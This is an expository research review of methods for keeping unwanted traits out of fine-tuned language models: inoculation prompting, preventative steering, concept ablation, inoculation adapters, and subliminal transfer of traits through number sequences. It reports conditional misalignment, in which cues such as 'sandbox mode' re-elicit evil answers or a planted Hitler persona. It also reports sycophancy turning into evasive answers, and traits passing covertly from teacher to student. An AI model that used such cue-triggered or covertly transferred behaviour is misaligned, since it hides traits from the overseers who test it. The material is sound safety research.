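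Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied this systematically in *Conditional misalignment*, their term for misalignment that appears only when a prompt contains cues related to the training context. They trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the same malicious-and-evil instruction, each with a different random seed, and tested them under a range of system prompts. Even "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI." brought misaligned answers back. The same prompts did not have this effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained on secure code. The cue was therefore triggering a behaviour that fine-tuning had put into the weights.

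In a related experiment, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on variously worded requests for insecure code for teaching purposes. Earlier work had found no emergent misalignment from these data, and their models showed almost none on standard questions. When they wrapped the same questions in a note about preparing materials for a class, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while models trained on secure code stayed near zero. The rate for GPT-4o was only 0.3%.

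One training set mixed 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography without naming him with about 3,000 harmless examples. The 90 questions all asked for the answer in a distinctive format. A model trained on this mixture gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when later questions asked for that format. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When the instruction was removed, seven of them called themselves Hitler in at most 1% of answers, compared with close to 100% when it was present. One of the ten failed to suppress the persona at all, and the researchers left it out of the tests with other prompts.

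The persona also came back at substantial rates under "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even under "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Results varied widely between runs. Under the prompt about being funny, the persona appeared in 0% of answers from some models and 90% from others. Broader misalignment followed the same pattern more weakly. Its rate was 6% with no system prompt and 13% with the training instruction, compared with 11% in models trained without inoculation. A different instruction, which asked for answers that a well-known 20th-century person might have given, suppressed the persona in every run, and only prompts very close to that instruction brought it back.

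These models all learned from answers that another source had written. To test whether this mattered, Dubiński and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B to write obviously false answers to trivia questions, then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each set under the same instruction. When the instruction was present at test time, 11.6% of GPT-4.1's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned after training on its own false answers, compared with 21.6% after training on Qwen's. Training on its own answers also stopped harmless and opposite prompts from triggering misalignment. This fits the surprise account, since the answers a model writes under an instruction are ones it was already likely to give. A similar experiment with Qwen3-32B did not show the same benefit.

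### Which prompts bring the behaviour back

Shared wording poorly predicts which prompts will act as cues. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) examined activations instead in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on five sets of harmful advice, using the malicious-and-evil instruction. The 7-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time on average with no system prompt, and 48.1% of the time with the training instruction restored.

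For each of many test prompts, the researchers recorded the model's activations at the last token before its answer and measured their cosine similarity to the average activations at the same point in the inoculated training examples. Prompts with more similar activations tended to bring back more misalignment, with rank correlations of 0.89 in the smaller model and 0.77 in the larger. The correlations were weaker, at 0.67 and 0.51, when similarity was measured between the texts of the prompts using a separate embedding model.

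In a second test, the suppressed habit was writing in capitals. Activation similarity predicted its return with correlations of 0.90 and 0.92, whereas text similarity gave slightly negative correlations. The capitals result is limited because the best predictions came from very late layers, where activations largely determine the next token. They may only reflect that the model is about to write a capital letter. The misalignment result is harder to explain this way because it relies on layers further from the output. Neither result establishes that activation similarity causes the behaviour to return. To test that for misalignment, Kwon and colleagues would have to change the activations directly and see whether the misalignment changed too.

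O'Brien and colleagues tried to avoid such accidental cues by creating a cue from scratch. They trained the model on 300 million tokens of synthetic documents about AI systems that misbehave only in a special quarantine context, marked by a newly invented token. They did this during midtraining, a stage between a model's initial training and the fine-tuning that turns it into an assistant. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice with the invented token in the system prompt, and removed the token for testing.

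The model gave risky advice at a rate of 0.21, compared with 0.49 for a model given the same system prompts but not the documents. On broader misalignment tests, the rates were 0.17 and 0.41. Ordinary inoculation prompting did better on risky advice and about equally well on the broader tests.

The model also gave risky advice in response to prompts that did not contain the new token. Telling it that it was in "sandbox mode" raised the rate of risky advice to 0.38, "simulation mode" to 0.43 and "quarantine mode" to 0.51. The last figure is about the same as without midtraining. Before fine-tuning on risky advice, the rate was 0.00 under all of these prompts, so the prompts alone did not produce the risky advice.

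### Less agreement without more correction

Removing a bad behaviour does not determine what the model does instead. The alternative to Spanish was English, which the model used by default. Replacing sycophancy is harder, because the model has to identify the user's mistake, reject it and give the right answer.

The 2026 workshop paper *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* tested this with a rebuilt version of the greatest-common-divisor task. It covered 16 instructions, each placed either before or after the user's message, with four training runs for each. Instructions placed after the message worked best, reducing agreement with false claims by 20.9 percentage points on average and by up to 55.3 points for individual instructions. Yet the models genuinely corrected the user in fewer than 0.6% of responses in every condition.

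The inoculated models had mostly replaced agreement with other failures. Some responses refused the task or gave no usable answer. Others appeared to disagree but kept the user's false answer or reasoning, or never committed to an answer. This happened whenever agreement was at least 10 points lower than in a model trained without inoculation. The paper also found that how strongly an instruction brought out sycophancy before training only weakly predicted its later effect, a weaker relationship than the correlation of 0.57 that Wichers and colleagues reported.

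The earlier success on sycophancy may therefore not mean that the model learned to correct users' mistakes. Wichers and colleagues counted how often the model confirmed a wrong solution, and measured its mathematics on separate questions in which the user proposed no solution. A model could improve on the first measure by becoming evasive and do well on the second without correcting anyone. Their training data may have encouraged this, since the user was always right and the model never saw an example of a correction. An instruction can reduce how much of a trait the model learns from its data, but it cannot make up for a kind of reply that is missing from the data.

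### Testing for absence and testing for a cue

A low score without the instruction shows that the trait is rare under the test prompts, but not that the weights have lost the trait or never learned it. Suppose a cue raises the rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 48%, but only one test prompt in 200 contains it. The average rate is then 0.24%, which is easy to mistake for noise. If no test prompt contains the cue, the average is zero however many answers the researchers collect.

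To test whether an unwanted behaviour is absent, researchers need a broad sample of the prompts that users will send. They should also record what the model does instead, or evasive answers will count as successes.

Testing for conditional behaviour requires searching for the cue. The work on conditional misalignment suggests trying the training instruction itself, close variants, its opposite, and harmless prompts that share its form. Each prompt should also be given to the original model and to a model fine-tuned on clean data, for comparison. If the original model also turns malicious when told to, the trained model may simply be obeying. Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation can increase such obedience. After training on cheating solutions, one of their Qwen2.5 models cheated more on request if it had been inoculated. But if only the inoculated model responds badly to a request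 for truthfulness, the behaviour comes from its training.

A search for cues that trigger a trained behaviour should cover more than the removed instruction, because a model can pick up cues from anywhere in its training data. O'Brien and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a model both for giving risky advice and for obeying detailed formatting rules, such as avoiding exclamation marks. At test time they removed the quarantine token used in training and asked unrelated questions. The model gave misaligned answers more often when those questions included formatting rules.

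## Adding a steering vector during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards

In preventative steering, researchers add a trait's steering vector throughout fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. The vector replaces the instruction used in inoculation prompting. Anthropic compares the method to a vaccine because adding an "evil" vector during training leaves the model less evil once the vector is removed.

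Anthropic's researchers call their vectors persona vectors. Their software takes a short description of a trait, generates prompts that bring out the trait or its opposite, and computes the vector from the model's answers to the two sets of prompts. The researchers tested vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts) on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using fine-tuning data that induces these traits. Some of the data looked mild, but fine-tuning on wrong answers to mathematics problems was enough to raise all three traits.

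Steering against a trait after training also reduced it but made the models less capable. Preventative steering had little or no effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

### How the weights compensate

If fitting the training answers requires more activation in the evil direction than the model has, fine-tuning must change the weights to produce it. A steering vector of the right size supplies the missing activation, so fine-tuning can fit the rest of the data without making that change. If the vector is too large, fine-tuning compensates by lowering the model's own activation in that direction. This reduction remains after the vector is removed, so the model can end up with less of the trait than it had before fine-tuning.

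Fine-tuning can teach a model's weights something equivalent to an added vector. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes a student model trained on number sequences from a teacher with a trait-inducing prompt. Over the first 1,000 training steps, the student's activations shifted steadily along a single direction close to the teacher's vector for that trait. When the teacher had a neutral prompt, the similarity stayed at about 0.1.

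A simple additive model, made for this text as an illustration, puts numbers on the compensation:

T_after = b + λ(t − kc − b)

Here b is the trait score before training and t is the score of the training answers. The vector has strength c, and k is the model's steerability in points per unit of strength, so the vector adds kc points to the score. (This k is unrelated to the k in the formula for inoculation prompting.) Training closes a share λ of the remaining gap to t.

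Suppose a model scores 5 before fine-tuning, the training answers score 90, and training closes 90% of the gap. Without a steering vector, the model ends at 5 + 0.9 × 85 = 81.5. If a vector supplies 30 points during training, the remaining gap is 55, and the model scores 5 + 0.9 × 55 = 54.5 once the vector is removed. If the vector supplies 60 points, the remaining gap is 25 and the final score is 27.5.

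Now suppose the model already scores 90. Ordinary training on the same answers would change nothing, but adding the vector raises the score to 60 points above the data. Training removes nine tenths of that excess, so the score without the vector falls to 90 − 54 = 36.

The formula also applies to harmless data. If the training answers show no more of the trait than the model does, t equals b, and the trait should fall by λkc. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering*, tried this with correct medical answers and with answers the model wrote itself, which give it almost nothing new to learn. Sycophancy and hallucination fell from above zero to about zero, evil stayed at zero, and MMLU scores hardly changed.

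The additive model puts no floor or ceiling on a trait, and it assumes that steerability stays constant while the weights change. It treats a trait as a single number, although a language model may learn a trait only in some contexts (conditionalization). It also has no term for what the data are supposed to teach, or for other behaviours that the vector disturbs.

Adding a steering vector during fine-tuning can have only a modest effect on what the model is meant to learn. Chen and Arditi taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy on them from about 6% to 93%. They expected this training to make the model more willing to invent facts, since new facts and invented ones are equally unfamiliar to it. When they added the hallucination vector during training, at the strength that kept hallucination at its original level, accuracy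 reached 79%. When they instead steered against hallucination after training, to the same level, accuracy fell to 37%.

### Vectors and instructions at matched strength

Preventative steering and inoculation prompting are hard to compare because either can look better if the researcher applies it more strongly. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) matched the two by how much harmless learning each one blocked.

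They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,681 malicious answers that the same model had written under evil instructions. In one example, the question is how to help someone become more open to different perspectives, and the answer recommends gaslighting and isolating the person. For preventative steering, they added the evil vector at every token in one of the model's 28 layers. For inoculation prompting, they drew an instruction at random from a small bank for each example. The size of the bank sets the strength of the inoculation, with larger banks protecting less. A second language model scored 200 answers from each trained model for evil on a scale from 0 to 100.

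To match the strengths of the instruction bank and the vector, the researchers put all the malicious answers in capital letters. A method that blocks only evil should still let the model learn to write in capitals. Without protection, the model wrote 99.4% of its letters as capitals. The smallest bank that preserved at least half of that rate had three instructions and gave 54.8% capitals. The closest match with the vector was at strength 2, which gave 50.8%.

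Stronger settings were less selective. With a single fixed instruction, the evil score on the capital-letter data was 1.8, but the model wrote only 2.4% of its letters as capitals. A vector strength of 9 gave an evil score of 1.4 and 11% capitals. Both settings blocked most of what the model could have learned from the data, but a researcher who measured only the evil score would have judged them far better than the weaker settings.

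The table gives the evil scores at the matched settings after training on the ordinary versions of the answers. The third-row figures for the vector and the instructions are calculated from the differences Grant and colleagues report, −61.0 and −0.7 points.

| Evil score before this training | Training answers | No protection | Vector | Three instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | intensely evil | 91.7 | 33.3 | 31.6 |
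| 0 | moderately evil | 34.3 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 91.7 | intensely evil | 91.4 | 30.4 | 90.7 |
| 34.3 | moderately evil | 30.3 | 2.1 | 29.9 |

The steering vector and the instructions have nearly indistinguishable effects on a model without the trait. If the model already has the trait, the vector removes most of it, while the instructions remove almost none.

With the vector, the model's score ended near 30 whether it started at 0 or at 91.7. The additive model gives this result when training closes nearly the whole gap, because the final score is then about t − kc regardless of the starting score. Grant and colleagues found the same at other strengths. At each strength, the number of points the vector removed from the evil model's score was within 2.8 of the number it prevented the original model from gaining.

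Constant steerability also fits the results fairly well at low strengths. On the capital-letter data, strengths of 0, 1, 2 and 3 left evil scores of 93.2, 61.1, 32.5 and 18.4. The first two units of strength each lowered the score by about 30 points, but the third lowered it by only 14.

The instructions probably fail on an existing trait because they raise it to a certain level, while a vector adds a fixed amount to whatever is there. An instruction to be evil therefore changes little in a model that already gives evil answers. In the formula for inoculation prompting, the instructed score then equals the score of the data, so there is nothing to learn or unlearn. Grant and colleagues similarly argue that evil answers are already unsurprising to a model with the trait, so an instruction can do little to make them less surprising.

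Single fixed instructions and the vector both lowered the models' scores more than further training without protection did, but the vector lowered them by much more. The moderately evil model started at 34.3. A single instruction lowered its score by an average of 8.7 points, which is 4.8 more than further unprotected training did, and the vector lowered it by 28.2 more than that training did. In two models with briefer evil training, single instructions lowered scores by 8.7 and 10.4 points more than further unprotected training did, and the vector by about 31 more in both.

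During training, the original model's evil score jumped early and then levelled off with the vector, but climbed gradually with the instructions. A comparison that stopped early would probably favour the instructions.

### Random and off-trait vectors

Grant and colleagues tested whether any vector would protect a model, either by disturbing training or by serving as a cue that is missing at test time. They repeated the experiment with sham vectors scaled to the same length as the evil one. The model kept 98% of the evil that it learned without protection when they used a random vector, and 95% when they used the sycophancy vector. Random and neutral instructions protected the model just as little, with 97% and 95% kept. With instructions to be sycophantic, the model kept 66% on average, but evil scores ranged from 12.1 to 84.0 depending on the instruction.

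The protection therefore depends on what the vector represents. Most of the evil behaviour that the protected models still learned was tied to the system prompt used in training. When the researchers changed that prompt at test time, the evil score fell from 33.3 to 4.8 in the model trained with the vector and from 31.6 to 1.2 in the model trained with the instructions. It fell by only 6.7 points in the unprotected model.

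Steering vectors for two related traits can differ in how much each one reduces learning of the other trait. Adding the evil vector at a strength of 5 during fine-tuning on sycophantic data reduced learned sycophancy from 94.1 to 59.2, while the sycophancy vector at the same strength reduced learned evil only from 91.7 to 81.4. Grant and colleagues predicted both results from gradient measurements before any fine-tuning.

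### What the gradient explains

Training reduces the loss, which is higher when the model assigns lower probability to the training text. The gradient is the direction in which a small change would increase the loss fastest, and training moves the opposite way. Grant and colleagues measured how closely this movement aligned with the evil vector at the steered layer, using the cosine, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for those at right angles and −1 for opposites. Training is increasing evil activation when the cosine is positive and reducing it when the cosine is negative.

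| Measurement | No protection | Vector | Three instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine at the start of training | 0.0122 | −0.0214 | 0.0023 |
| Loss on the evil answers at the start | 3.703 | 3.968 | 3.358 |
| Change in evil activation after training, control removed | +5.7 | −7.0 | +2.2 |

The last row is the most direct evidence that the weights compensate for the vector. After training with the vector, the model's own evil activation was lower than in the original model, but its evil score had risen from 0 to 33.3. It must therefore have learned some of the trait in a way that this one direction does not capture.

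The losses count against a simple version of the vaccine explanation. The instructions made the evil answers easier to predict, as expected if the instructions accounted for the trait. At a strength of 2, the vector made the answers harder to predict, by about as much as a random vector of the same length. The loss was lowest at a strength of 0.75, yet protection kept improving at much higher strengths, with the evil score falling from 63.3 at a strength of 1 to 33.3 at 2 and 2.8 at 9.

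The gradient and the loss are closely connected. Because the same vector v is added at every token, the change in the total loss L for a small increase in strength c is

dL/dc = sum over tokens of (gᵢ · v)

where gᵢ is the gradient of the loss at token i. As long as the data call for more evil activation than the model has, the sum is negative and a stronger vector lowers the loss. Where the sum reaches zero, the loss is at its minimum. Past that point the vector supplies more than the data call for, so the loss rises and training starts to reduce the model's own evil activation. Relieving the weights of the need to learn a trait is therefore only the first stage. The strengths that protect best lie in the second, where the weights learn to counteract the vector.

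Grant and colleagues then altered the gradient without adding a vector to the activations. Forcing the gradient's evil component to reduce evil activation lowered the score after one pass through the evil data from 90.0 to 0.5. Forcing it to increase evil activation produced a score of 97.7 even on harmless data. The same changes along a random direction had no effect. The sign of the evil component can therefore determine whether the model acquires the trait. The intervention is crude, however, because forcing evil activation upwards cut the coherence of the answers from 89.4 to 31.0, and forcing it in either direction for more than one pass made the model incoherent.

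When the evil component was deleted, the model without protection still reached 89.6, so it did not need that component to learn the trait. With the vector, deletion raised the score from 23.6 to 43.2, which means that the reversed gradient accounted for part of the protection. With the instructions, the score hardly changed, from 1.2 to 1.1, so the protection from inoculation prompting does not depend on this direction.

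The size of the gradient shift also doesn't reliably predict how well a method protects against a trait. Grant and colleagues repeated the measurement on other traits and three other models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the vector at its matched strength shifted the gradient much more than a single instruction did, but the evil score was 55.8 with the vector and 0.9 with the instruction. In Qwen2.5-7B, the hallucination vector strongly reversed the gradient but lowered learned hallucination only from 99.3 to 86.0.

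In Qwen3-4B, the evil vector at a strength of 2 raised the untrained model's evil score to 42.8. Applying it at the same strength during training cut learned evil from 90.4 to 42.2, roughly the reduction the additive model predicts. A vector for talking like a pirate, at a strength of 3, produced no pirate speech in the untrained model, which scored 0.1, but during training it cut learned pirate speech from 95.2 to 2.5. Steerability measured from behaviour would have predicted no protection against pirate speech. The vector may have moved the untrained model's activations a long way, but not far enough to change its words, and a single trait score can miss such a shift.

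### Removing a direction, and adding an adapter

Deleting a direction during fine-tuning sounds like the opposite of adding it, but the results can be similar. kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, removed directions linked to misalignment while models trained on insecure code. For a direction u of length 1, the operation is

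h′ = h − (h · u)u

which leaves the activation h with no component along u. It also blocks the gradient along u.

To find the directions, the researchers analysed how ordinary fine-tuning on the same code had changed the model's activations. They also used sparse autoencoders, which split activations into components that people can try to interpret. They then read the texts that activated each candidate direction most strongly and kept the directions whose texts concerned topics such as crime, violence or secrets. After training, the models still wrote insecure code when run without any intervention, but their rate of misaligned answers to general questions was 18 times lower than after ordinary fine-tuning in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and 6 times lower in Mistral Small 24B. Training on fewer examples did not separate insecure coding from general misalignment to the same degree, so the models had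 not simply learned less.

*Persona Vectors* offers an explanation for why ablating the evil direction resembles preventative steering. A well-behaved model may have a negative component along that direction, say −4. Ablation sets it to 0, which adds 4 units in the direction of evil, as preventative steering would.

The researchers who developed concept ablation later tested this explanation on their two models by separating the method's effect on activations from its effect on gradients. In one model, changing only the activations worked nearly as well as the full method, as the explanation predicts. In the other, changing only the activations gave no protection, while blocking only the gradient recovered most of the full method's benefit. Concept ablation therefore seems to work in two ways, and nobody has established which will matter more in a given model.

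The second result seems to conflict with the experiment in which Grant and colleagues deleted the evil component of the gradient and the model still became evil. The difference may be because they deleted a single direction, chosen in advance, whereas concept ablation removes several that fine-tuning is known to use. When only one direction is blocked, training may produce the same behaviour through others.

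Vectors and instructions are both limited because they usually start from something the model can already do. When Grant and colleagues instructed Qwen3-4B to be evil, none of its 1,000 answers counted as evil, and the vector they extracted from those answers gave no protection. They had to compute a vector by running the model on another model's evil text instead.

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, use a trained adapter instead of a steering vector. They first train a low-rank adapter on examples of the unwanted trait alone. They then freeze it and keep it attached while they train a second adapter on data that contain both wanted and unwanted traits. Finally, they discard the first adapter and keep the second. Like a steering vector, the first adapter supplies the trait during training without being part of the final weights. It can also supply an ability that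 the original model lacks.

In one test, the training answers were in French, disguised with a cipher that shifts each letter by an amount that depends on its position in the word. The aim was for the model to learn French without learning the cipher. No instruction could make the original model use the cipher, and inoculation prompting did not stop the model from learning it. With the inoculation adapter, the model learned to speak French without reliably learning the cipher, even though it had never seen an undisguised French word in training. Preventative steering worked in two of the three set-ups with traits that instructions could not bring out, and the adapters worked in all three.

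Across all nine set-ups, the basic adapter strongly suppressed unwanted traits but preserved less of the wanted ones than preventative steering or inoculation prompting did. Concept ablation did worse on average than the leading methods. The confidence intervals are wide, and the ranking varied between set-ups. The cipher result still shows that a trait can stay out of the weights when the control can supply it, even if the model had no disposition towards the trait and instructions could not measurably elicit it.

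### Using a vector to improve what the weights learn

Training with a steering vector that is later removed can also strengthen a wanted ability. In *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*, Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on worked solutions written by people or by other models. For each question, they used the difference between the activations for the reference solution and those for the model's own attempt as a steering vector. While the model trained on the solution, they either added the vector at a middle layer or rotated the activations slightly towards it, and they used no vector at test time.

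On school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 58.8% after ordinary fine-tuning and 62.8% after training with the rotation, over three runs of each. The gain was larger when the solutions came from a model that reasons at length before answering, in a style very different from the student's. With those solutions, accuracy on harder problems rose from 18.1% to 33.5%. Results on programming tasks changed little, and Llama-3.2-3B gained little at the default layer.

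A random vector lowered accuracy on the school problems from 59.1% to 54.8% in a single run, so the direction mattered here as it did for evil. The improvement was in the trained weights, and adding the proper vector back at test time made the model worse.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the vector supplies the style and format of the reference solutions, so training can concentrate on what makes them correct. Consistent with this, training with the vector changed the activations in a direction almost at right angles to it (cosine about −0.05), so the weights had learned neither the vector nor its opposite. Ordinary fine-tuning moved the activations partly along the vector. The result resembles the case in the additive model where the vector roughly fills the gap, and differs from the evil experiments, where a strong vector drove the model's own activation below its starting level.

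### Effects on refusal

Fine-tuning with a vector for one trait can change an untargeted behaviour, even after the vector is removed. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, trained three models on data that induce sycophancy or hallucination, with vector strengths from 0 to 3. They then removed the vector and tested how the models handled harmful requests. Previous evaluations of the method had looked mainly at general ability, and the models showed no problem there. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 percentage points within any series of strengths, and the answers stayed coherent.

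Training with the hallucination vector had its largest lasting effect on refusal rather than on hallucination, its target. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the share of requests that succeeded fell from 61.0% to 22.0% in Llama-3.1-8B, from 72.3% to 4.4% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 91.2% to 6.3% in Qwen2.5-14B. Hallucination scores fell much less and were still between 70.0 and 94.6 at the highest strength. Most of the change in refusal came at strengths up to 1.25, where hallucination scores were still above 96 in every model.

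Part of this improvement may come from the vector preventing damage that the training data would otherwise cause. Without any vector, the models trained on hallucination data fulfilled far more harmful requests than those trained on sycophancy data (61% against 8% in Llama, for example), so the hallucination data seem to weaken refusal. The improvement was also uneven. On XSTest, which covers other kinds of unsafe request, the two Qwen models still complied with roughly 25 to 43% of requests at the higher strengths.

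The sycophancy vector caused smaller shifts, and their direction varied by test. In Llama, success on HarmBench rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while compliance on XSTest fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. In the larger Qwen model, success on HarmBench was unchanged at 48%, and compliance on XSTest rose from 42% to 59%.

Each of these figures comes from a single training run, so the smaller changes could be noise. The drop of 39 to 85 points on HarmBench is much less likely to be noise, since it appeared in all three models. Tang and colleagues compared each steered model with one that had the same training without the vector, but did not test a random vector. It is therefore unclear whether the hallucination direction is entangled with refusal or whether other vectors of the same length would have preserved refusal too.

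## Fine-tuning on outputs produced under control

Researchers who want a controlled behaviour to persist can generate training examples with the control on, then fine-tune a model on them without it. The idea comes from context distillation, which trains a model to reproduce the effect of a fixed prompt without the prompt. *SkillCore* (Liu, Ai and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work of this kind, from 2021 onwards.

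The additive model from the previous section needs one change. The control no longer contributes during training, but it has raised the score of the examples from b to t = b + kc. Training closes a share λ of the gap between the model and the examples:

T_after = b + λ(b + kc − b) = b + λkc

Suppose a model scores 5 for a trait, and fine-tuning closes 90% of the gap between the model's score and that of its training examples. If the examples are generated under a control that adds 60 points, they score 65, and the fine-tuned model scores 5 + 0.9 × 60 = 59 without the control. If the control adds 30 points, the fine-tuned model scores 32. Using a stronger control to generate the examples therefore increases the trait in the fine-tuned model, whereas applying a stronger vector during fine-tuning reduces the trait that remains once the vector is removed.

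Retention is 0.9 in both cases (54/60 in the first and 27/30 in the second). In this model, retention equals λ regardless of how steerable the behaviour is, but the number of points that remain grows with steerability. A study that reports only retention could miss an effect of steerability that the raw scores would show.

### Steered answers for an unsteered model

The formula assumes that researchers train once, on every answer the controlled model gives. Vector-Steered Policy Optimization, described in *VSPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026), departs from both assumptions. It modifies GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm in which the model writes a group of answers to each question and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. When the model rarely shows the wanted behaviour, the answers in a group differ too little and GRPO learns slowly, so the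 method uses steering to make the answers more varied.

To build a vector, a stronger model rewrote the trained model's own answers in two opposite styles, for example for experts and for beginners. The vector came from 200 such pairs. During training, the model answers each question at several steering strengths, such as −0.3, −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.3, and each answer earns

reward = correctness + w × steering strength

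where w sets how much the behaviour counts. The steering strength stands in for a grade, so nobody has to judge the style of each answer.

Suppose w is 1 and a correct answer earns 1 point, so that each answer's reward is its score for correctness plus its steering strength. Correct answers at strengths −0.3, 0 and 0.15 earn 0.7, 1 and 1.15, while wrong answers at −0.15 and 0.3 earn −0.15 and 0.3. The average is 0.6, so training favours the correct answer at 0.15 most and makes the wrong answer at 0.3 less likely, even though its steering strength was the highest. The algorithm applies this update to the model without the vector, so the model learns to write the better steered answers without steering.

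The strengths balance around zero, so training on all the answers equally would shift the style very little. The reward determines which way it shifts. Gains can also accumulate, because each round's answers come from the model trained in the previous round. If the favoured answers always lie kc above the model's current level, n rounds raise that level to about b + nλkc, until the scale ends or the vector stops working. Zhang and colleagues found that the vector kept working, with the same strength producing steadily more expert answers from later versions of the model.

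They trained Qwen3-4B and tested it without steering on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored how expert each explanation was. The table compares the vector with two alternatives. One rewarded the right style during GRPO but used no control. The other added an instruction while the model wrote its answers and removed it before the update.

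| Training | MMLU-Pro, aiming for expert | MMLU-Pro, aiming for elementary | MATH, aiming for expert | MATH, aiming for elementary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3 | 26.3 | 26.5 | 26.5 |
| Reward only | 30.6 | 25.8 | 27.0 | 24.3 |
| Instruction | 30.5 | 26.1 | 39.8 | 20.1 |
| Steering vector | 64.3 | 12.4 | 46.1 | 19.9 |

On MMLU-Pro, fine-tuning on outputs produced with the vector had a much larger lasting effect than fine-tuning on outputs produced with the instruction, but this does not establish that vectors transfer better in general. Asking Qwen for expert explanations sometimes made them more elementary than its usual ones, and if an instruction barely changes the training examples, fine-tuning has little to pass on. On MATH, where the aim was elementary explanations, the two methods had almost equal effects.

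The text of the examples may also matter. The original model assigned much higher probability to steered answers than to answers written under an instruction, especially when the aim was expertise. Answers close to what a model would write anyway may be easier for it to learn, which would raise λ.

Accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose from 44.0% to 75.4% in the expert model and 73.7% in the elementary one. Reinforcement learning probably accounts for much of the gain, since training with the reward but without a control raised accuracy to 63.5% and 60.1%.

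In another experiment, the prompts pressed the model to agree with a wrong answer, and the original model was right 23.6% of the time. Many groups of sampled answers contained no correct answer for GRPO to reinforce. Steering towards independent reasoning during training made correct answers more common, so GRPO could reinforce them, and the final model was right 64.2% of the time without the steering vector.

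### What number sequences carry

The training examples in the experiments above show the behaviour openly. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, from June 2026, tests whether a steering vector can pass from a teacher model to a student through text that shows no sign of it. The teacher was a copy of Qwen2.5-7B that continued lists of numbers while a vector shifted its activations at one layer. The students were fresh copies of the same model, trained on those numbers without the vector. Some vectors represented a style, such as talking like a pirate, and others were random.

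To see what a student has learned, the researchers run the student and the original model on the same prompts under a neutral instruction. They subtract the original model's average activations from the student's, which gives the shift Δh that training caused. Activation similarity is the cosine between this shift and the teacher's vector v:

similarity = (v · Δh) / (length of v × length of Δh)

If v is (3, 0) and the student has shifted by (1, 0.5), the cosine similarity is 3 / (3 × 1.118), or 0.89. A shift of (0.1, 0.05) also gives 0.89, although it is a tenth as long. The measure therefore shows whether the student moved in the teacher's direction but not how far, so it cannot serve as a retention ratio.

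In students trained with low-rank adapters, similarity passed 0.5 within the first 1,000 steps for every vector, including the random ones. Full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, gave lower values, but they were still above 0.3 for every trait. The students also adopted the teachers' styles in ordinary text, though less often after full fine-tuning than with adapters.

A student could learn the direction without showing the corresponding behaviour. The vectors for baby talk and Gen-Z slang rarely changed the teacher's own style, and students learned these directions but not the styles. In the additive model, such a vector has a k close to zero, so training can write it into the weights without transferring much behaviour.

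Training on a teacher's numbers can pass a vector to the student because a model with the vector predicts those numbers better. In one test, the teacher wrote numbers under an instruction to love cats. Adding the corresponding vector to the original model lowered its loss on these numbers from 0.727 to 0.682 per token, about a third of the reduction from the cat instruction. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher's activations but kept the instruction, the student acquired almost none of the preference.

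The effect depends on the student and teacher sharing the same base model. After training on the cat-loving teacher's numbers, Qwen2.5-7B students named the cat as their favourite animal 67.7% of the time, up from 2.0%. Qwen2.5 models of four other sizes were trained on the same numbers, and none of their rates rose by more than 0.7 percentage points.

Whether a preference is passed on also depends on the training procedure. With instructed teachers, full fine-tuning did not pass on the preference in any of three models. Training adapters passed it on with Adam, an optimiser that scales the step for each weight separately, but not with plain gradient descent. The gradient has a small but consistent component along the teacher's vector. Under plain gradient descent, a few weights with very large gradients dominate the update, so this component has little effect. Other researchers have reported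 success with plain gradient descent after tuning the settings, but the paper's experiments did not reproduce this.

These results favour the explanation based on the control method. With the same model and the same numbers, λ can be near zero or substantial depending on which weights the researchers train and how they update them.

### Ten generations of students

If each student becomes the teacher of the next, small losses should compound. In the additive model, where every student starts from the same original model, generation n scores

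Tₙ = b + λⁿ(T₀ − b)

In September 2026, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues tested this in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 90 examples that expressed a preference for owls, then had it continue number sequences. A filter kept only outputs made of digits and punctuation. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on those outputs and had it write the next set, and so on for ten generations. They ran three such chains, using adapters throughout.

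Each model answered the same 20 prompts, which asked it to choose an animal. The visible measure was the share of answers that mentioned an owl. The internal measure was how far the model's activations on these prompts had moved from the original model's, along the direction in which the teachers of the other two chains had moved. Unlike cosine similarity, this measure takes distance into account.

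| Measure | Teacher | Generation 1 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers naming an owl | 1.00 | 0.556 | 0.211 |
| Internal probe at layer 24, relative to the teacher | 1.00 | about 0.75 | 0.575 |

The original model never mentioned an owl in 300 answers. Between the first and tenth generations, the preference visible in the answers fell by well over half, while the probe's measurement fell by about a quarter. An owl has to beat every other animal to be named, so a modest fall in the underlying preference may cause a larger fall in how often the answers name one.

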